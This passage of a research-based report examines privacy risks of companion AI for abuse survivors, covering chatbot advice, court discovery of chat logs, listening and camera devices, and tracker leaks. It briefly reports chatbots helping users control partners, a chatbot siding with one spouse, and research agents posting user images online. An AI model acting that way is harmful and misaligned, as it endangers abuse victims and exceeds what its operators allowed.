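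Prakash and colleagues tested the quality of advice more systematically. They gathered 385 questions about technology abuse from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and chose 193 to cover every type of abuse on their list. They asked these questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors of partner violence, one of which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends. Two researchers judged the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety.

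The researchers rated 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% left out critical safety warnings. In eight answers about spyware on a phone, for example, GPT-4o recommended a VPN, which encrypts internet traffic but does not remove spyware. They had instructed the models to put survivors' safety first, so a survivor who typed her question without that instruction might have got worse answers.

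The 81% includes answers that were merely incomplete. Tabassum and colleagues found guidance that could do damage in about a fifth of the chatbot responses they checked. Prakash's team also tested only one reply per question, using general models from 2024 and early 2025 that are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a survivor would get today.

The team also surveyed 114 survivors about whether they could act on the advice. Some found the answers "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and others pointed to the cost. Some worried that an answer didn't account for the chance that the abuser would escalate.

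Newer models still differ widely in whether they help a user give in to a controlling partner. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested seven models in nine languages with versions of an invented request from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her location. She has refused once, now blames herself, and asks for help writing an apology that promises to do as he says. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five wrote it at least some of the time, and refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese.

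Some replies were contradictory. In English, Gemini 3.5 Flash told the woman that her boyfriend's argument was manipulative, then drafted a letter in which she agreed to turn on location sharing. If she sent the letter, he would have her written agreement to the tracking. If he read the chat, he would see that she had complained about him and that the chatbot had called his argument manipulative. An answer that helps her recognise the abuse could therefore put her in danger if he finds it.

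Chatbots made for survivors are not necessarily more private. Chang and colleagues cite an audit by Poveda and colleagues (2026), which found that 16 of 36 purpose-built domestic-violence chatbots had no privacy policy. Without a policy, a survivor cannot find out who can read her conversations or how long the service keeps them, though the lack of one does not prove that the service mishandles them.

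Human advocates often work under strict confidentiality rules that do not apply to chatbots. *Considerations of using AI chatbots for Domestic Violence Support*, a page from the US domestic-violence service Next Step, explains that its advocates cannot confirm that they know a client without the client's clear consent. A survivor can also call an advocate from a friend's house or a workplace without leaving a transcript on her own phone, although the call may still appear on a bill her partner sees.

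Deleting a conversation can help, but a partner who checks the phone often may notice that yesterday's chats are missing. A survivor can avoid this if she has a device and account he has never accessed, but many don't.

### When the abuser uses the chatbot

Abusers can ask chatbots for help too. Of the 193 questions that Prakash's team used, 54 seemed to come from people who wanted to monitor a partner rather than from victims. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, examine this danger in a UK report on chatbots and violence against women and girls. They divide the abuse into four types:

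- *Chatbot-driven*: the chatbot starts the abuse, for instance by sending unwanted sexual messages.
- *Chatbot-enabled*: the chatbot helps a user to stalk, harass or groom someone.
- *Chatbot-simulated*: the chatbot acts out abuse, such as rape or incest, in a role-play with the user.
- *Chatbot-normalising*: the chatbot agrees with or trivialises abusive views.

McGlynn and colleagues argue that chatbot-enabled abuse is more dangerous than older technology abuse because the advice is so detailed and personal. They also criticise companies for treating abusive output as misuse by the customer. For example, the policies of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, prohibit stalking but do not explain how the model would recognise or block a request that could help a stalker. They recommend a new criminal offence of deploying a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm.

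The four types classify abuse by what the chatbot does, so a husband who reads his wife's chats does not fit neatly into any of them. The research behind the report is also limited. The researchers searched more than 2,300 studies and found 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls, along with four recent policy reports. Six of the 12 studies concerned Replika, nine used data from 2023 or earlier, and only five were peer-reviewed.

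An abuser's chatbot can also hold a detailed record of someone who never agreed to use it. In *Chapter One*, a first-person essay on Substack, jessmaeve says her partner of 23 years gave a chatbot her texts and transcripts of her calls. He built a custom version to go through her journals, poems and essays, and asked it whether she was manipulative or hiding something. She says he treated the output as proof and used it to question her. A pause in a call was treated as evasion, and a mistaken date as evidence of a lie.

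She also says he required her to give friends and relatives the number of a phone line that recorded every call. If so, their words went into the transcripts too. Nobody has published independent confirmation of her account, and her former partner's side is missing. She describes physical violence, sexual coercion and control of her money alongside the use of AI, and she does not claim that the chatbot caused the abuse.

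There is somewhat better evidence that spouses use chatbots against each other in arguments. For Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Futurism interviewed more than a dozen people who said AI had helped end their relationships. All were anonymous, and nearly all were in divorce proceedings. Futurism also reviewed chat logs, recordings and court records.

In one recording, a woman driving with her wife and two small children complains about her wife to ChatGPT's voice mode. She asks it to respond as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. The chatbot tells the wife that her request not to fight in front of the children is a form of avoidance. Another woman's ten-year-old son heard his parents arguing and begged them not to divorce. She gave his message to ChatGPT and asked it to write the reply.

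Several of the people Dupré described said their spouses had accused them of abuse after long conversations with ChatGPT. They deny the abuse, and some may be telling the truth, but others may be abusers whose partners finally recognised what was happening. Dupré acknowledges that some of the relationships may have been bad. One-sided interviews, even supported by some chat logs, can't establish which accusations were true.

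The spouse in the passenger seat and the ten-year-old have very little control over what the chatbot company holds, because neither can open the account to correct a false claim or delete a message. If the product has a memory feature, it may save "my wife is emotionally abusive" as a fact about the user's life and use it in later conversations. This is an inference from how memory works, and the Futurism report does not describe such a case.

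### Chats in divorce and custody disputes

A partner who can't get into an account may be able to demand its contents in a lawsuit. In the United States, civil lawsuits usually include discovery, in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. If one side refuses, the other can ask a judge to order disclosure. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains that AI chat logs can fall within discovery, but the federal Stored Communications Act restricts the use of subpoenas to get them from the company that stores them. A spouse is therefore more likely to get the chats by demanding them from the person who wrote them.

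Waldvogel and De Vynck reviewed public records and local news for the Washington Post and found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher, because parties don't have to present everything they collect. None of the cases the article describes is a divorce or custody dispute.

A search of someone's devices during a lawsuit can uncover their chatbot conversations. When a Michigan tyre salesman's former employer sued him, his lawyer offered a complete search of his devices. The employer found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. It argued that he had tampered with evidence, and in August 2026 the judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees. A survivor who deletes chats to hide them from her husband could face a similar accusation if a court case has started or she expects one.

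Most of the argument in court so far concerns two US protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Judges in 2026 have disagreed about how these apply to chatbots:

| Case | Whose chats | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner*, federal court, New York, February | A fraud defendant who discussed his defence with Claude | No protection |
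| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court, Michigan, February | A civil plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected |
| *Assini v Hayward*, state court, New York, June | A civil defendant without a lawyer | Protected |
| *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, state court, Massachusetts, June | The plaintiff's romantic partner | No protection |

Rakoff (2026) held in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine covered the defendant's exchanges with Claude. One reason, according to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* (2026), was that the consumer version could expose what he wrote to the company running it. On the same day, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result and refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material about their use of AI. In *Assini*, the judge threw out subpoenas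 that the other side had sent to an AI provider for a defendant's prompts, uploads and outputs, according to National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026).

*Shealy* was a business dispute, but of the four cases it comes closest to a couple's private life. Costello and Tierney (2026), in *Client AI use can sink work product protection*, report that the court ordered the production of documents the plaintiff's romantic partner had made with ChatGPT while seeking legal help. Someone who uses a chatbot to help a partner with a lawsuit can therefore create documents that the other side is able to obtain.

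None of the four rulings came from a family court. Dentons' *What Happens When You Ask AI About Your Divorce?* argues that *Heppner* has clear implications for divorce and custody, but that is a law firm's opinion. The two more protective rulings would protect few companion chats because they cover work on a lawsuit. Ruth was not preparing for a lawsuit when she told Theo about kissing her colleague, so her lawyer would have to argue that the messages were irrelevant or that the demand was too broad.

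In a custody dispute, a husband's lawyer might argue that the wife's chats with a companion AI bear on her fitness as a parent. Daily Journal's *California's companion chatbot law may be creating discoverable records* suggests that a spouse could use months of messages expressing hopelessness or hostility in this way. The article is a lawyer's prediction, and a judge might decide that a parent's late-night complaints to a chatbot prove very little, but the other parent may already have read them by then.

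### Court cases as a form of control

Some abusers use court proceedings to continue controlling a former partner. 1GC's *Re A & B (Children) (Private Law Finding of Fact Hearing)* (2026) summarises an English case in which the Family Court found clear evidence that a father's controlling behaviour had continued after separation, including in how he conducted the litigation. The court also found that he had physically abused one child and made up allegations that the mother had abused both. 1GC is the chambers of the mother's barrister, so its summary emphasises the findings in her favour.

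The summary does not mention AI chats, but they could make this kind of abuse easier. A former husband could demand every conversation since the wedding and read things he can no longer reach by picking up his ex-wife's phone. Even if the judge refused most of the request, she would have to pay a lawyer to object and might have to reread the chats to decide what was relevant. A judge who recognises the pattern can narrow the request or limit who may see the material.

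The abuser's own chats may also be subject to legal discovery. If jessmaeve's account is accurate, her former partner's prompts would show what he recorded and what he was trying to make her admit. She says lawyers and police often dismissed AI's role in the abuse.

### The same chats as evidence of abuse

Chat logs can help victims prove what happened. In May 2026, OpenAI told the FBI that a Florida man had repeatedly described plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend, according to a police affidavit that Waldvogel and De Vynck cite. Police identified her and learned that he had also been sending her anonymous texts. They said his messages to ChatGPT made the threats more credible. He pleaded guilty in August to stalking and making electronic threats, and a judge sentenced him to eight years of probation.

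Other chatbots are designed to collect evidence from survivors. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026), a review of 40 papers, found 26 that described chatbots built to support survivors by recording violent incidents, helping them report to the authorities or connecting them with services. Rhiana Spring, who founded the survivor chatbot Sophia, told Nonprofit Quarterly that one of its aims is "to gather evidence". The review describes what developers set out to build, so the number of papers does not show how often such records have helped anyone in court.

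A dated description that a survivor writes an hour after an assault can be more useful than her memory two years later. A series of dated entries may also show a pattern, such as her husband taking her car keys whenever she arranges to see her sister. This could be especially valuable in coercive control cases, where each incident may sound trivial on its own.

But a survivor's chat log is weaker evidence than the Florida man's, because his messages contained his own threats and hers would describe what somebody else did. Any chatbot replies calling her a victim would be based only on what she told it, and her husband's lawyer could argue that they encouraged her to exaggerate. Photographs, medical records or the abuser's own texts would make her account much harder to dismiss.

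The record also has to survive until she needs it. If her husband can open the account, he could delete the record, as another woman's abuser deleted the journal she had kept of his violence. A copy held by an advocate or a trusted friend would be safer.

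## Microphones, cameras and connected devices

A typed chat contains only what the user chose to write. A device with a microphone can also record a visiting sister, an argument or a telephone call, and a camera can also capture faces and the inside of a bedroom. Other sensors record where someone is or how they slept. Many of the people in these records never chose to use the product and may not know it exists.

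Companies sell some of these devices as companions, while others begin as note-takers or cameras and become more like companions. More are probably coming. PYMNTS's *Friend's Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI's Screenless Future a Voice* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI is developing a screen-free speaker meant to act as a humanlike companion.

### Listening wristbands and pendants

In October 2026 Amazon released the Bee Frontier, a $74.99 wristband with two microphones and no screen. It processes speech in real time, and Amazon says it deletes the audio afterwards (Rao, 2026, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*). The transcripts and summaries remain, and the owner can open them in a phone or desktop app or through some Echo speakers. Customers who don't subscribe get 14 days of summaries and "memory". If Amazon hides older material rather than deleting it,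 a partner who got into the account could pay $11.99 for a month's subscription and read it.

Amazon says that only the customer can open the transcripts unless they choose to share them. It also describes a feature that looks for patterns across months of conversations, emails, calendar entries and health data, including trends in mood and "shifts in your relationships". A jealous husband with access to such an account might not need to read any transcripts, because a summary could suggest that his wife had been happier since March, and her calendar could show whom she had been meeting.

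The record may also be wrong. The Independent reported that early reviews found Bee often confused real conversations with online videos and television programmes. If Ruth, the invented teacher, watched a drama about an affair, her notes might contain a confession she never made. Once the audio was gone, she would find it hard to prove that the words came from the drama.

The Friend pendant is designed as a companion. According to The Gadgeteer (2026), the version released in July 2026 costs $249, listens all the time and talks back through a speaker. Its memory covers 30 days of conversation, or more for $10 a month. But constant listening doesn't guarantee a useful record. A Fortune (2025) reviewer wore an earlier model while her partner broke up with her by phone. When she asked the pendant for advice, it had picked up only "fragments" of the call.

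### Camera glasses

Companies shipped about 2.25 million pairs of smart glasses without a display in the first three months of 2026, and Meta had 69.2% of the market, according to Fortune (2026). The assistant in Meta's glasses starts listening when the wearer says a wake phrase or presses the touchpad. Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) explains that the recording includes any background sound. By default, the company stores the audio and transcript for up to a year, and trained reviewers may listen to the audio after Meta changes its pitch. Meta deletes accidental recordings within 90 days of detecting the mistake. The wearer can open and delete recordings in the Meta AI app.

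When someone wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses asks the assistant about something in view, the glasses take a picture for it to analyse. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* says that Meta stores this picture but does not put it in the wearer's camera roll. A wearer who checked only their photo gallery for pictures to delete would miss it.

In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Kenya had seen some of the footage from Meta's glasses while labelling images to train the company's AI. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* adds that workers described seeing people having sex, undressing and using the toilet.

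Abusive partners can also use the glasses themselves. Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, said in early 2026 that its technology team was seeing more cases of abuse involving smart accessories, including glasses used to secretly record survivors. It did not say how many cases involved glasses or which brands.

### Companion toys

Bondu makes a cuddly toy that uses AI to talk with children. In January 2026 two security researchers found they could log in to the company's web console with an ordinary Google account and read more than 50,000 chat transcripts. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* lists names, birth dates and family details among the exposed data. Bondu quickly closed the console and said it had found no sign that others had misused it.

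According to dev.ua, the company had kept transcripts of essentially every conversation with the toys, except those somebody had deleted manually. The files also contained reports on each child and the developmental goals parents had chosen.

Digital Watch's *Critical AI toy security failure exposes children's data* describes the console as a parental portal. Even a secure portal would let a parent read what a child says to the toy in private. Most parents would use it to check that the toy's responses were appropriate, but a separated father could use it to learn what happens at the mother's house.

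### Connected sex devices

Lovense makes sex toys that people control through an app. In 2025 researchers disclosed two security flaws in its accounts. Security Affairs' *Lovense flaws expose emails and allow account takeover* explains that one let an outsider find the email address behind any username, and the other let them take over an account using only its email address. Kaspersky's *Lovense vulnerabilities* says the second flaw worked even on administrator accounts.

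The first flaw was especially dangerous for webcam performers, who advertise their usernames but keep their email addresses private to avoid harassment. BeyondMachines' *Email disclosure and account takeover flaws reported in Lovense* (2025) reports that the researchers told Lovense about both flaws on 26 March. The company repeatedly said it had fixed flaws when it had not, and at one point said a fix would take 14 months. It repaired both on 30 July, two days after the researchers went public. Lovense told SC Media UK that it had no evidence of anyone misusing customers' data.

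These account flaws meant that a stranger could connect a sex-toy account to a real person, which is often the hardest step in extortion. They don't show what the toys record. If a company added an AI companion to such a product, the same account might also hold erotic conversations and a record of when the device was used. This is an inference, and Lovense's failures do not prove that any company stores all of this together.

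The Bee wristband, Meta's glasses and the Bondu toy all make records of speech or images:

| Product | What starts a recording | What remains | Who can open it | What people nearby can notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee wristband | A button press | Transcripts and summaries | Whoever can sign in to the account | A green light |
| Meta glasses | A wake phrase, a touch or an accident | Audio and transcripts for up to a year; pictures taken for the assistant | The account holder and, for some material, Meta's reviewers | A white light for photographs and video |
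| Bondu toy | A conversation with the toy | Transcripts and reports on the child | Parents and the company; in January 2026, anyone with a Google account | Unclear |

### When one person runs the household's devices

Research on smart homes gives the best indication of how an abusive partner might use companion devices. For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (2023), Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues interviewed three survivors and 17 people who support survivors in the United States. The interviewees described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices, from hidden cameras to thermostats that abusers controlled remotely. The sample was small and mostly white women in the Midwest, and most accounts were second-hand, so the study is better evidence of how this abuse works than of how often it happens.

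Shared devices often have one administrator. Stephenson and colleagues cite earlier research that found the person who installs a device has the most control over it and may deliberately restrict other residents. In *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, a 2020 review, Alshehri and Ben Salem argue that smart homes make domestic abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser.

One survivor in the interview study had a Ring video doorbell. Her partner said he could not view its camera feed on his phone, but she searched the settings and found his phone listed as an authorised device. The doorbell kept a log of live viewing, though he could have deleted entries before she got home. After they separated, she asked Amazon, which owns Ring, to disconnect him, but the company told her it could not do so without the password to his account.

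Four interviewees described abusers who kept watching through cameras or doorbells after moving out. One survivor's abuser had left the house, but the doorbell was still linked to his account. She called it unfair that somebody could be "not physically there, but digitally there". Restraining orders may not help, because they can require someone to leave a home without requiring them to give up control of its devices.

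Smart speakers are the connected devices most like companion AI. In one case, an abuser used a speaker to find out when his victim would be at the grocery store, then confronted her there. In another, a man barred from the family home kept watching the household by accessing recordings from the Alexa device inside it. The same record later helped the case against him, and an advocate said he faced many more charges for breaking his bail conditions.

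Wearables can reveal a survivor's location too. The charity Refuge describes a woman it calls Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser got into cloud accounts linked to the watch and found her at her emergency accommodation. Refuge also knows of abusers using health trackers to follow step counts or exploit fertility data.

Perpetrators have covertly used smart assistants, according to Brodie's *Lessons from the Frontline*. The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at 'alarming' rate, charity warns* reports 829 referrals to Refuge's technology and economic abuse team in 2025, up from 512 in 2024. *Lessons from the Frontline* reports that referrals rose by 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. These periods overlap, so the two increases partly count the same cases. Both increases cover every kind of abuse the team handles, and may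 reflect greater awareness of the service.

### A gift from the account holder

Suppose Ruth's husband gives her a listening wristband, sets it up and keeps control of the account. She starts using it as a diary on the drive home from school, and one evening she records a conversation with her sister about moving out. He reads the transcript that night. Amazon promises that only the customer can see the transcripts, but this would not protect Ruth because her husband controls the account and is therefore the customer.

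This scenario is an inference, and no confirmed case of an abuser doing this with a companion device has come to light. But each part resembles something survivors or specialists have described. ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims* quotes Leonie Tanczer, a security researcher at University College London, as saying an abuser can simply buy an Amazon Echo, set it up at home and monitor people as the account holder. Some abusers also look at what a voice assistant has stored, as the man who accessed the family's Alexa recordings did.

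The evidence for gifts to children is stronger. Refuge's *What is technology-facilitated abuse?* says that abusive partners insist on giving children technology during contact arrangements to monitor them online. Freed and colleagues heard similar accounts in New York. A talking toy would fit this pattern. A seven-year-old might tell it the name of her new school or that Mummy cries at night, and a father with access to the parental account could read what she said. A mother who took the toy away could upset the child and alert the father.

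Ruth might eventually suspect the wristband because her husband knew something she had said aloud while alone in the car, but proving it would be harder. Most participants in the interview study described a case in which abuse through a device was obvious to the victim but the device showed no evidence of it. If Ruth reset the wristband or left it in a drawer, her husband would probably notice, and advocates in the study warned that such changes can make an abuser more dangerous.

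### Recording lights

Meta has made the light on its glasses easier to see. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) says that the light is 2 mm across on the second generation, up from 0.9 mm on the first, and that the glasses stop taking photographs or video if someone covers it. But some people sell services that disable the light. Meta says it is removing the sellers' advertisements and suspending their accounts, according to Biometric Update.

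Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta is testing prototype glasses that collect continuous audio and take photographs every few seconds. Executives have discussed leaving the recording light off while these features run. Under these plans, which could change, Meta would not store the raw recordings and wearers could not open them, but wearers could ask the AI what it had seen or heard.

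A light also helps only people who know what it means. *I wore Friend, the AI companion that listens all day*, a Tom's Guide review, reports that the pendant's light stayed on whenever it was listening, which was nearly always. People who asked about the pendant took it for a fashion statement, a microphone or a health device. Ruth would know from the green light on her husband's gift that the microphone was on, but she couldn't tell from it who could read the transcript.

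### Why deleting the audio is not enough

Some products avoid sending recordings to a company by turning speech into text on the device or the user's phone. This leaves fewer copies for a hacker to steal or a contractor to hear. It offers much less protection against a partner, who can read the text on the same phone.

Deleting the audio after transcription removes the speaker's voice, which friends might recognise, along with crying, slurred speech and sounds from the next room. An extorter who has only text also has weaker proof.

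But a transcript still contains the words, dates and names, which are usually what would hurt the victim. A partner would have to listen to hours of audio to find one remark about a lawyer, but he can search a transcript for "lawyer" in seconds. If he quotes the sentence back to Ruth, she will know that she said it, whether or not an outsider would believe him. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, when someone speaks to Alexa through its website, Amazon automatically deletes the audio but treats the resulting text like any typed request.

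People who appear in someone else's transcript have even less control over it. Limitless used to sell a pendant that records conversations, and according to its notice to bystanders, how long a recording is kept depends mainly on the person who made it. Limitless recommends that anyone worried about their audio contact that person. Someone recorded by an abusive partner would therefore have to ask him to delete the recording, which would not necessarily have been illegal under consent laws.

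## Trackers, model suppliers and linked accounts

When Ruth, the invented teacher, sends Theo a message, the company behind the app may pass it to several other businesses, most of which she has never heard of. Each one that keeps a copy is another place a thief could steal it from. The main danger is that one of them loses or sells her data to somebody who would threaten her.

### Who receives what

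The message goes to servers that the app's developer usually rents from a hosting company. If the developer doesn't run its own AI model, those servers forward the message to a model supplier, which generates Theo's reply. Some developers use an aggregator, a company that distributes requests among many suppliers.

The model supplier may receive more than the latest message. Jazlan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracking Conversations* that a chatbot combines each new message with the current chat history and any memories it is using, then sends all of this to the model. A supplier that sees Ruth's message about dinner may therefore also see the earlier one about kissing a colleague.

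Code in the app or web page sends data to advertising companies and to analytics companies, which show the developer how people use the product. A payment processor charges Ruth's card. If she connects her calendar or photographs, the app can also collect information from them. The table includes both data flows that researchers have measured and flows that are ordinary business practice.

| Recipient | What it may receive | What may identify the user |
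|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Everything the app stores, though encryption may make it unreadable | Account details |
| Aggregator or model supplier | Messages, recent history, memories and replies | Often only what the user wrote |
| Analytics company | Clicks and errors, and sometimes the conversation | Email address, IP address or cookies |
| Advertising company | Evidence that someone uses the app, and sometimes a chat's title or address | Advertising ID, cookies or a coded email address |
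| Payment processor | The amount, date and merchant | Real name and card details |
| Linked account provider | A record that the user connected the app | The name on that account |

### Leaks from model suppliers

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes how his team at the security company Dragos planted fake login details in two million prompts to AI services. If anyone tried to use them, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read. Intruders had broken into at least three suppliers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Cornelißen reports in *Dragos* (2026) that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July 2026.

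*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes the theft of prompts from three model suppliers used by OpenRouter, an aggregator. At one supplier, intruders took every test prompt that arrived during a few short periods, and someone tried to use some of the stolen details within hours. At the other two, some of the stolen prompts carried an instruction not to retain the data. OpenRouter removed three suppliers and stopped classifying 125 of its connections to models as "zero data retention". It said nobody had breached its own systems.

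Some prompts reached strangers without any hacking. Dragos found a marketplace that sent each prompt to the cheapest reseller, who could turn on logging and read it. The resellers the researchers traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. A companion app that used such a marketplace to save money could send a user's sexual conversation to one of these resellers.

The tests used Dragos's own prompts, so they don't show whether any companion user lost data. The people who tried the fake logins seem to have wanted access to computers rather than confessions. But stolen prompts from a companion app would contain confessions, and a thief could search for them, as the Vastaamo extortionist did in therapy notes.

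Other suppliers have lost control of user data. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* describes an outsider who downloaded prompts from Together AI and tested secrets found in them. The model maker DeepSeek left users' chat histories exposed, as Nolan reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (2025). OpenAI said in September 2026 that its research agents had posted 53 images from users on outside hosting sites, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (2026). The company says it cannot trace the images to individual users, so it presumably cannot warn the people affected.

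An older case did involve sexual chats. Researchers at the security firm Permiso deliberately published a key to their own Amazon cloud account, with logging turned on, to see what thieves would do with it. Within minutes, a service selling AI sex chats was using the key, according to Krebs on Security (2024). The researchers could read the sexual conversations that the service's customers were having through the account.

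### The exposure at 302.ai

302.ai gives customers access to models from several companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026 Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in cloud storage that anyone could open. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) says the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth, contact information and home addresses. Another 26,000 compressed files held conversation summaries, user messages, AI replies and attachments.

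Several logs came from a customer-support chatbot belonging to a prominent sex doll manufacturer, which Cybernews did not name. Customers who contacted the manufacturer had not chosen 302.ai and probably did not know it was involved. A strong password with the manufacturer would not have kept their questions from being exposed.

A support chat could be more useful to an extortionist than a long erotic conversation with an anonymous companion. The subject of a chat with the doll company could be enough to embarrass a customer, and a customer asking about a delivery would have had good reason to type an address. It is unclear whether the company's logs were among those containing addresses.

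Tech Times UK reports that 302.ai took the files offline after the researchers contacted it, and that the researchers found no evidence of malicious access. This is therefore a documented exposure with no known extortion. The support records are not companion records, but a companion app that stored its chats with the same supplier could have exposed its users in the same way.

### Trackers on 20 chatbot websites

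Jazlan and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbot websites and sent each one the message "pregnancy test near me". They chose this message because it combines a health question with a request for something nearby. They recorded the data the browser sent and searched it for the message, the reply, and the test user's name and email address, including encoded versions.

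Seventeen of the 20 sites shared information with at least one third party. All 17 contacted analytics companies, and 12 contacted advertising companies. The other three sites were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. Gemini used Google Analytics, which the researchers did not count as a third party because Google owns both.

Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records website visits so developers can replay what visitors saw and did. On a chatbot site, the recorded page contains the conversation. Clarity received the user's exact message and parts of the reply, along with the user's name and email address, which also appeared on the page. All three sites' privacy policies named some outside companies but left out Clarity.

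SeaArt's chatbot answered the pregnancy question with several sentences of role-play, so its result is the closest of the three to a companion conversation. During the session, the site contacted 13 advertisers and sent TikTok a hashed version of the user's email address. Hashing turns an address into a string of characters that is the same on every site, so TikTok could use it to recognise the user elsewhere.

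Seven of the services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity, Qwen and Mistral) offered a private mode, and the researchers repeated the test there. They found no conversation content or identifying information going to any third party. They counted 13 connections between a chatbot and an outside domain, compared with 178 in normal mode, but the second figure covers all 20 services, so comparing them overstates the reduction. None of the seven is mainly a companion product, so the result doesn't show that a companion app's private mode would work as well.

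The study covered websites, not phone apps, and each normal session contained only one message. It used Chrome, which did not block trackers the way Safari and Firefox do, so some users of other browsers would have had less exposure.

### What a chat's title or address reveals

Many chatbots name a conversation after its first message. Five of the 20 sites put the test message or a word from it, such as "pregnancy", in the web page's title. Tracking code often collects page titles automatically, and Kimi's chat title reached Google's advertising systems. If Ruth's first message were "How do I hide an affair from my husband?", the title alone could reveal the affair.

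A chat's web address usually contains an identifier, a string of letters and numbers that reveals nothing by itself. Fifteen of the sites sent the address or the identifier to third parties. These recipients can tell when two visits concern the same chat. They can also read the whole conversation if anyone with the link can open the page, but not if the page requires the user to sign in.

Researchers at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish research institute, found links of this second kind when they examined ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. The institute's *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) says that Grok and Perplexity gave trackers, such as Meta's, links to conversations that had weak access controls. TikTok also collected page information from Grok that contained the exact words of messages. Refusing non-essential cookies helped only in some cases.

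The institute calls these findings preliminary and does not report that a tracking company opened anyone's chat. Its results differ from those of Jazlan and colleagues, who did not see Perplexity send a chat's address or identifier to any third party. Perplexity may have changed its site between the tests, or the two teams may have used different pages or settings. Neither Grok nor Perplexity is a dedicated companion app.

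### Therapy, coaching and companion apps

The best evidence on phone apps comes from *What's On Your Mind?*, in which Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching, including Replika and the role-play app Talkie. They searched each app's software for trackers, monitored the connections that 20 of the apps made in use, and compared the results with the apps' privacy policies.

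Of the 25 apps, 24 contained at least one tracker that their policies did not list. The researchers counted 127 trackers across the apps, and the policies listed 19 of them. Some trackers only report crashes, which is much less intrusive than advertising, but 14 of the 20 apps the researchers monitored contacted at least one advertising or marketing service.

Many users also cannot find out which AI company receives their messages. Fourteen policies said that outside AI companies process user data, but only five named any. The policy for Rosebud, a journalling app, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq, but the app also downloaded a list of models that included one from Google. The policies for three apps with a chatbot as their main feature, including Talkie, did not mention outside AI processing. These apps may run on their developers' own models, so the omission does not prove that the developers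 concealed a supplier.

Rocky, a coaching app, sent the text of each coaching message to an Amazon service that turns text into speech. It then stored the audio in files whose names included the spoken sentence, so anyone who saw only the list of files could have read what the coach had told the user. Rocky's policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech generation.

The researchers could see which companies an app contacted, but usually not what it sent. They could decrypt the traffic of only eight apps, and they could not follow data after it reached the developer's servers. Their tracker counts therefore show where apps could have shared data, but do not prove that Facebook or anyone else received a conversation.

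Most of the 25 apps are wellness products, and most of the 20 websites are general assistants. The clearest results for companion and role-play products are these:

| Product | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI website | Sent the user's email address to error-reporting and feature-testing services, and chat addresses to third parties | Jazlan and colleagues |
| PolyBuzz website | Sent chat addresses to third parties and an advertising cookie to Facebook | Jazlan and colleagues |
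| Replika app | Contained six trackers, none named in its policy; said that outside AI services process messages but did not name them | Georgiou and colleagues |
| Talkie app | Contained 21 trackers, none named in its policy | Georgiou and colleagues |

These four results suggest that companion companies use much the same tracking services as other app developers. None of them shows readable companion chats going to an advertiser.

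### Linked accounts and card statements

A nickname no longer hides Ruth's identity once she connects the app to something in her real name. Pi and Ash, two of the chatbots that Georgiou and colleagues tested, accepted only Google or Apple accounts at sign-up. Leaving an app can also create a record, because 15 of the 25 apps let users request deletion only by email. Ruth's husband might then find a message in her sent mail asking a companion company to erase her data.

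A few calendar entries could identify her, such as a staff meeting, her son's dental appointment and a wedding anniversary. Talkie asked for permission to read and change the phone's calendar, but its policy didn't mention this. Talkie and Replika asked for storage access that includes the photo library on older versions of Android. Photographs can show a face, a house or a school badge, and may record where the user took them.

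An app that requests a permission may not use it. After the researchers contacted the developers, Noah said that its app did not use the camera. Limbic said that its microphone permission came from another company's customer-support software and promised to remove the permission. Until a developer removes such a permission, it still allows a kind of data collection that the app may not need.

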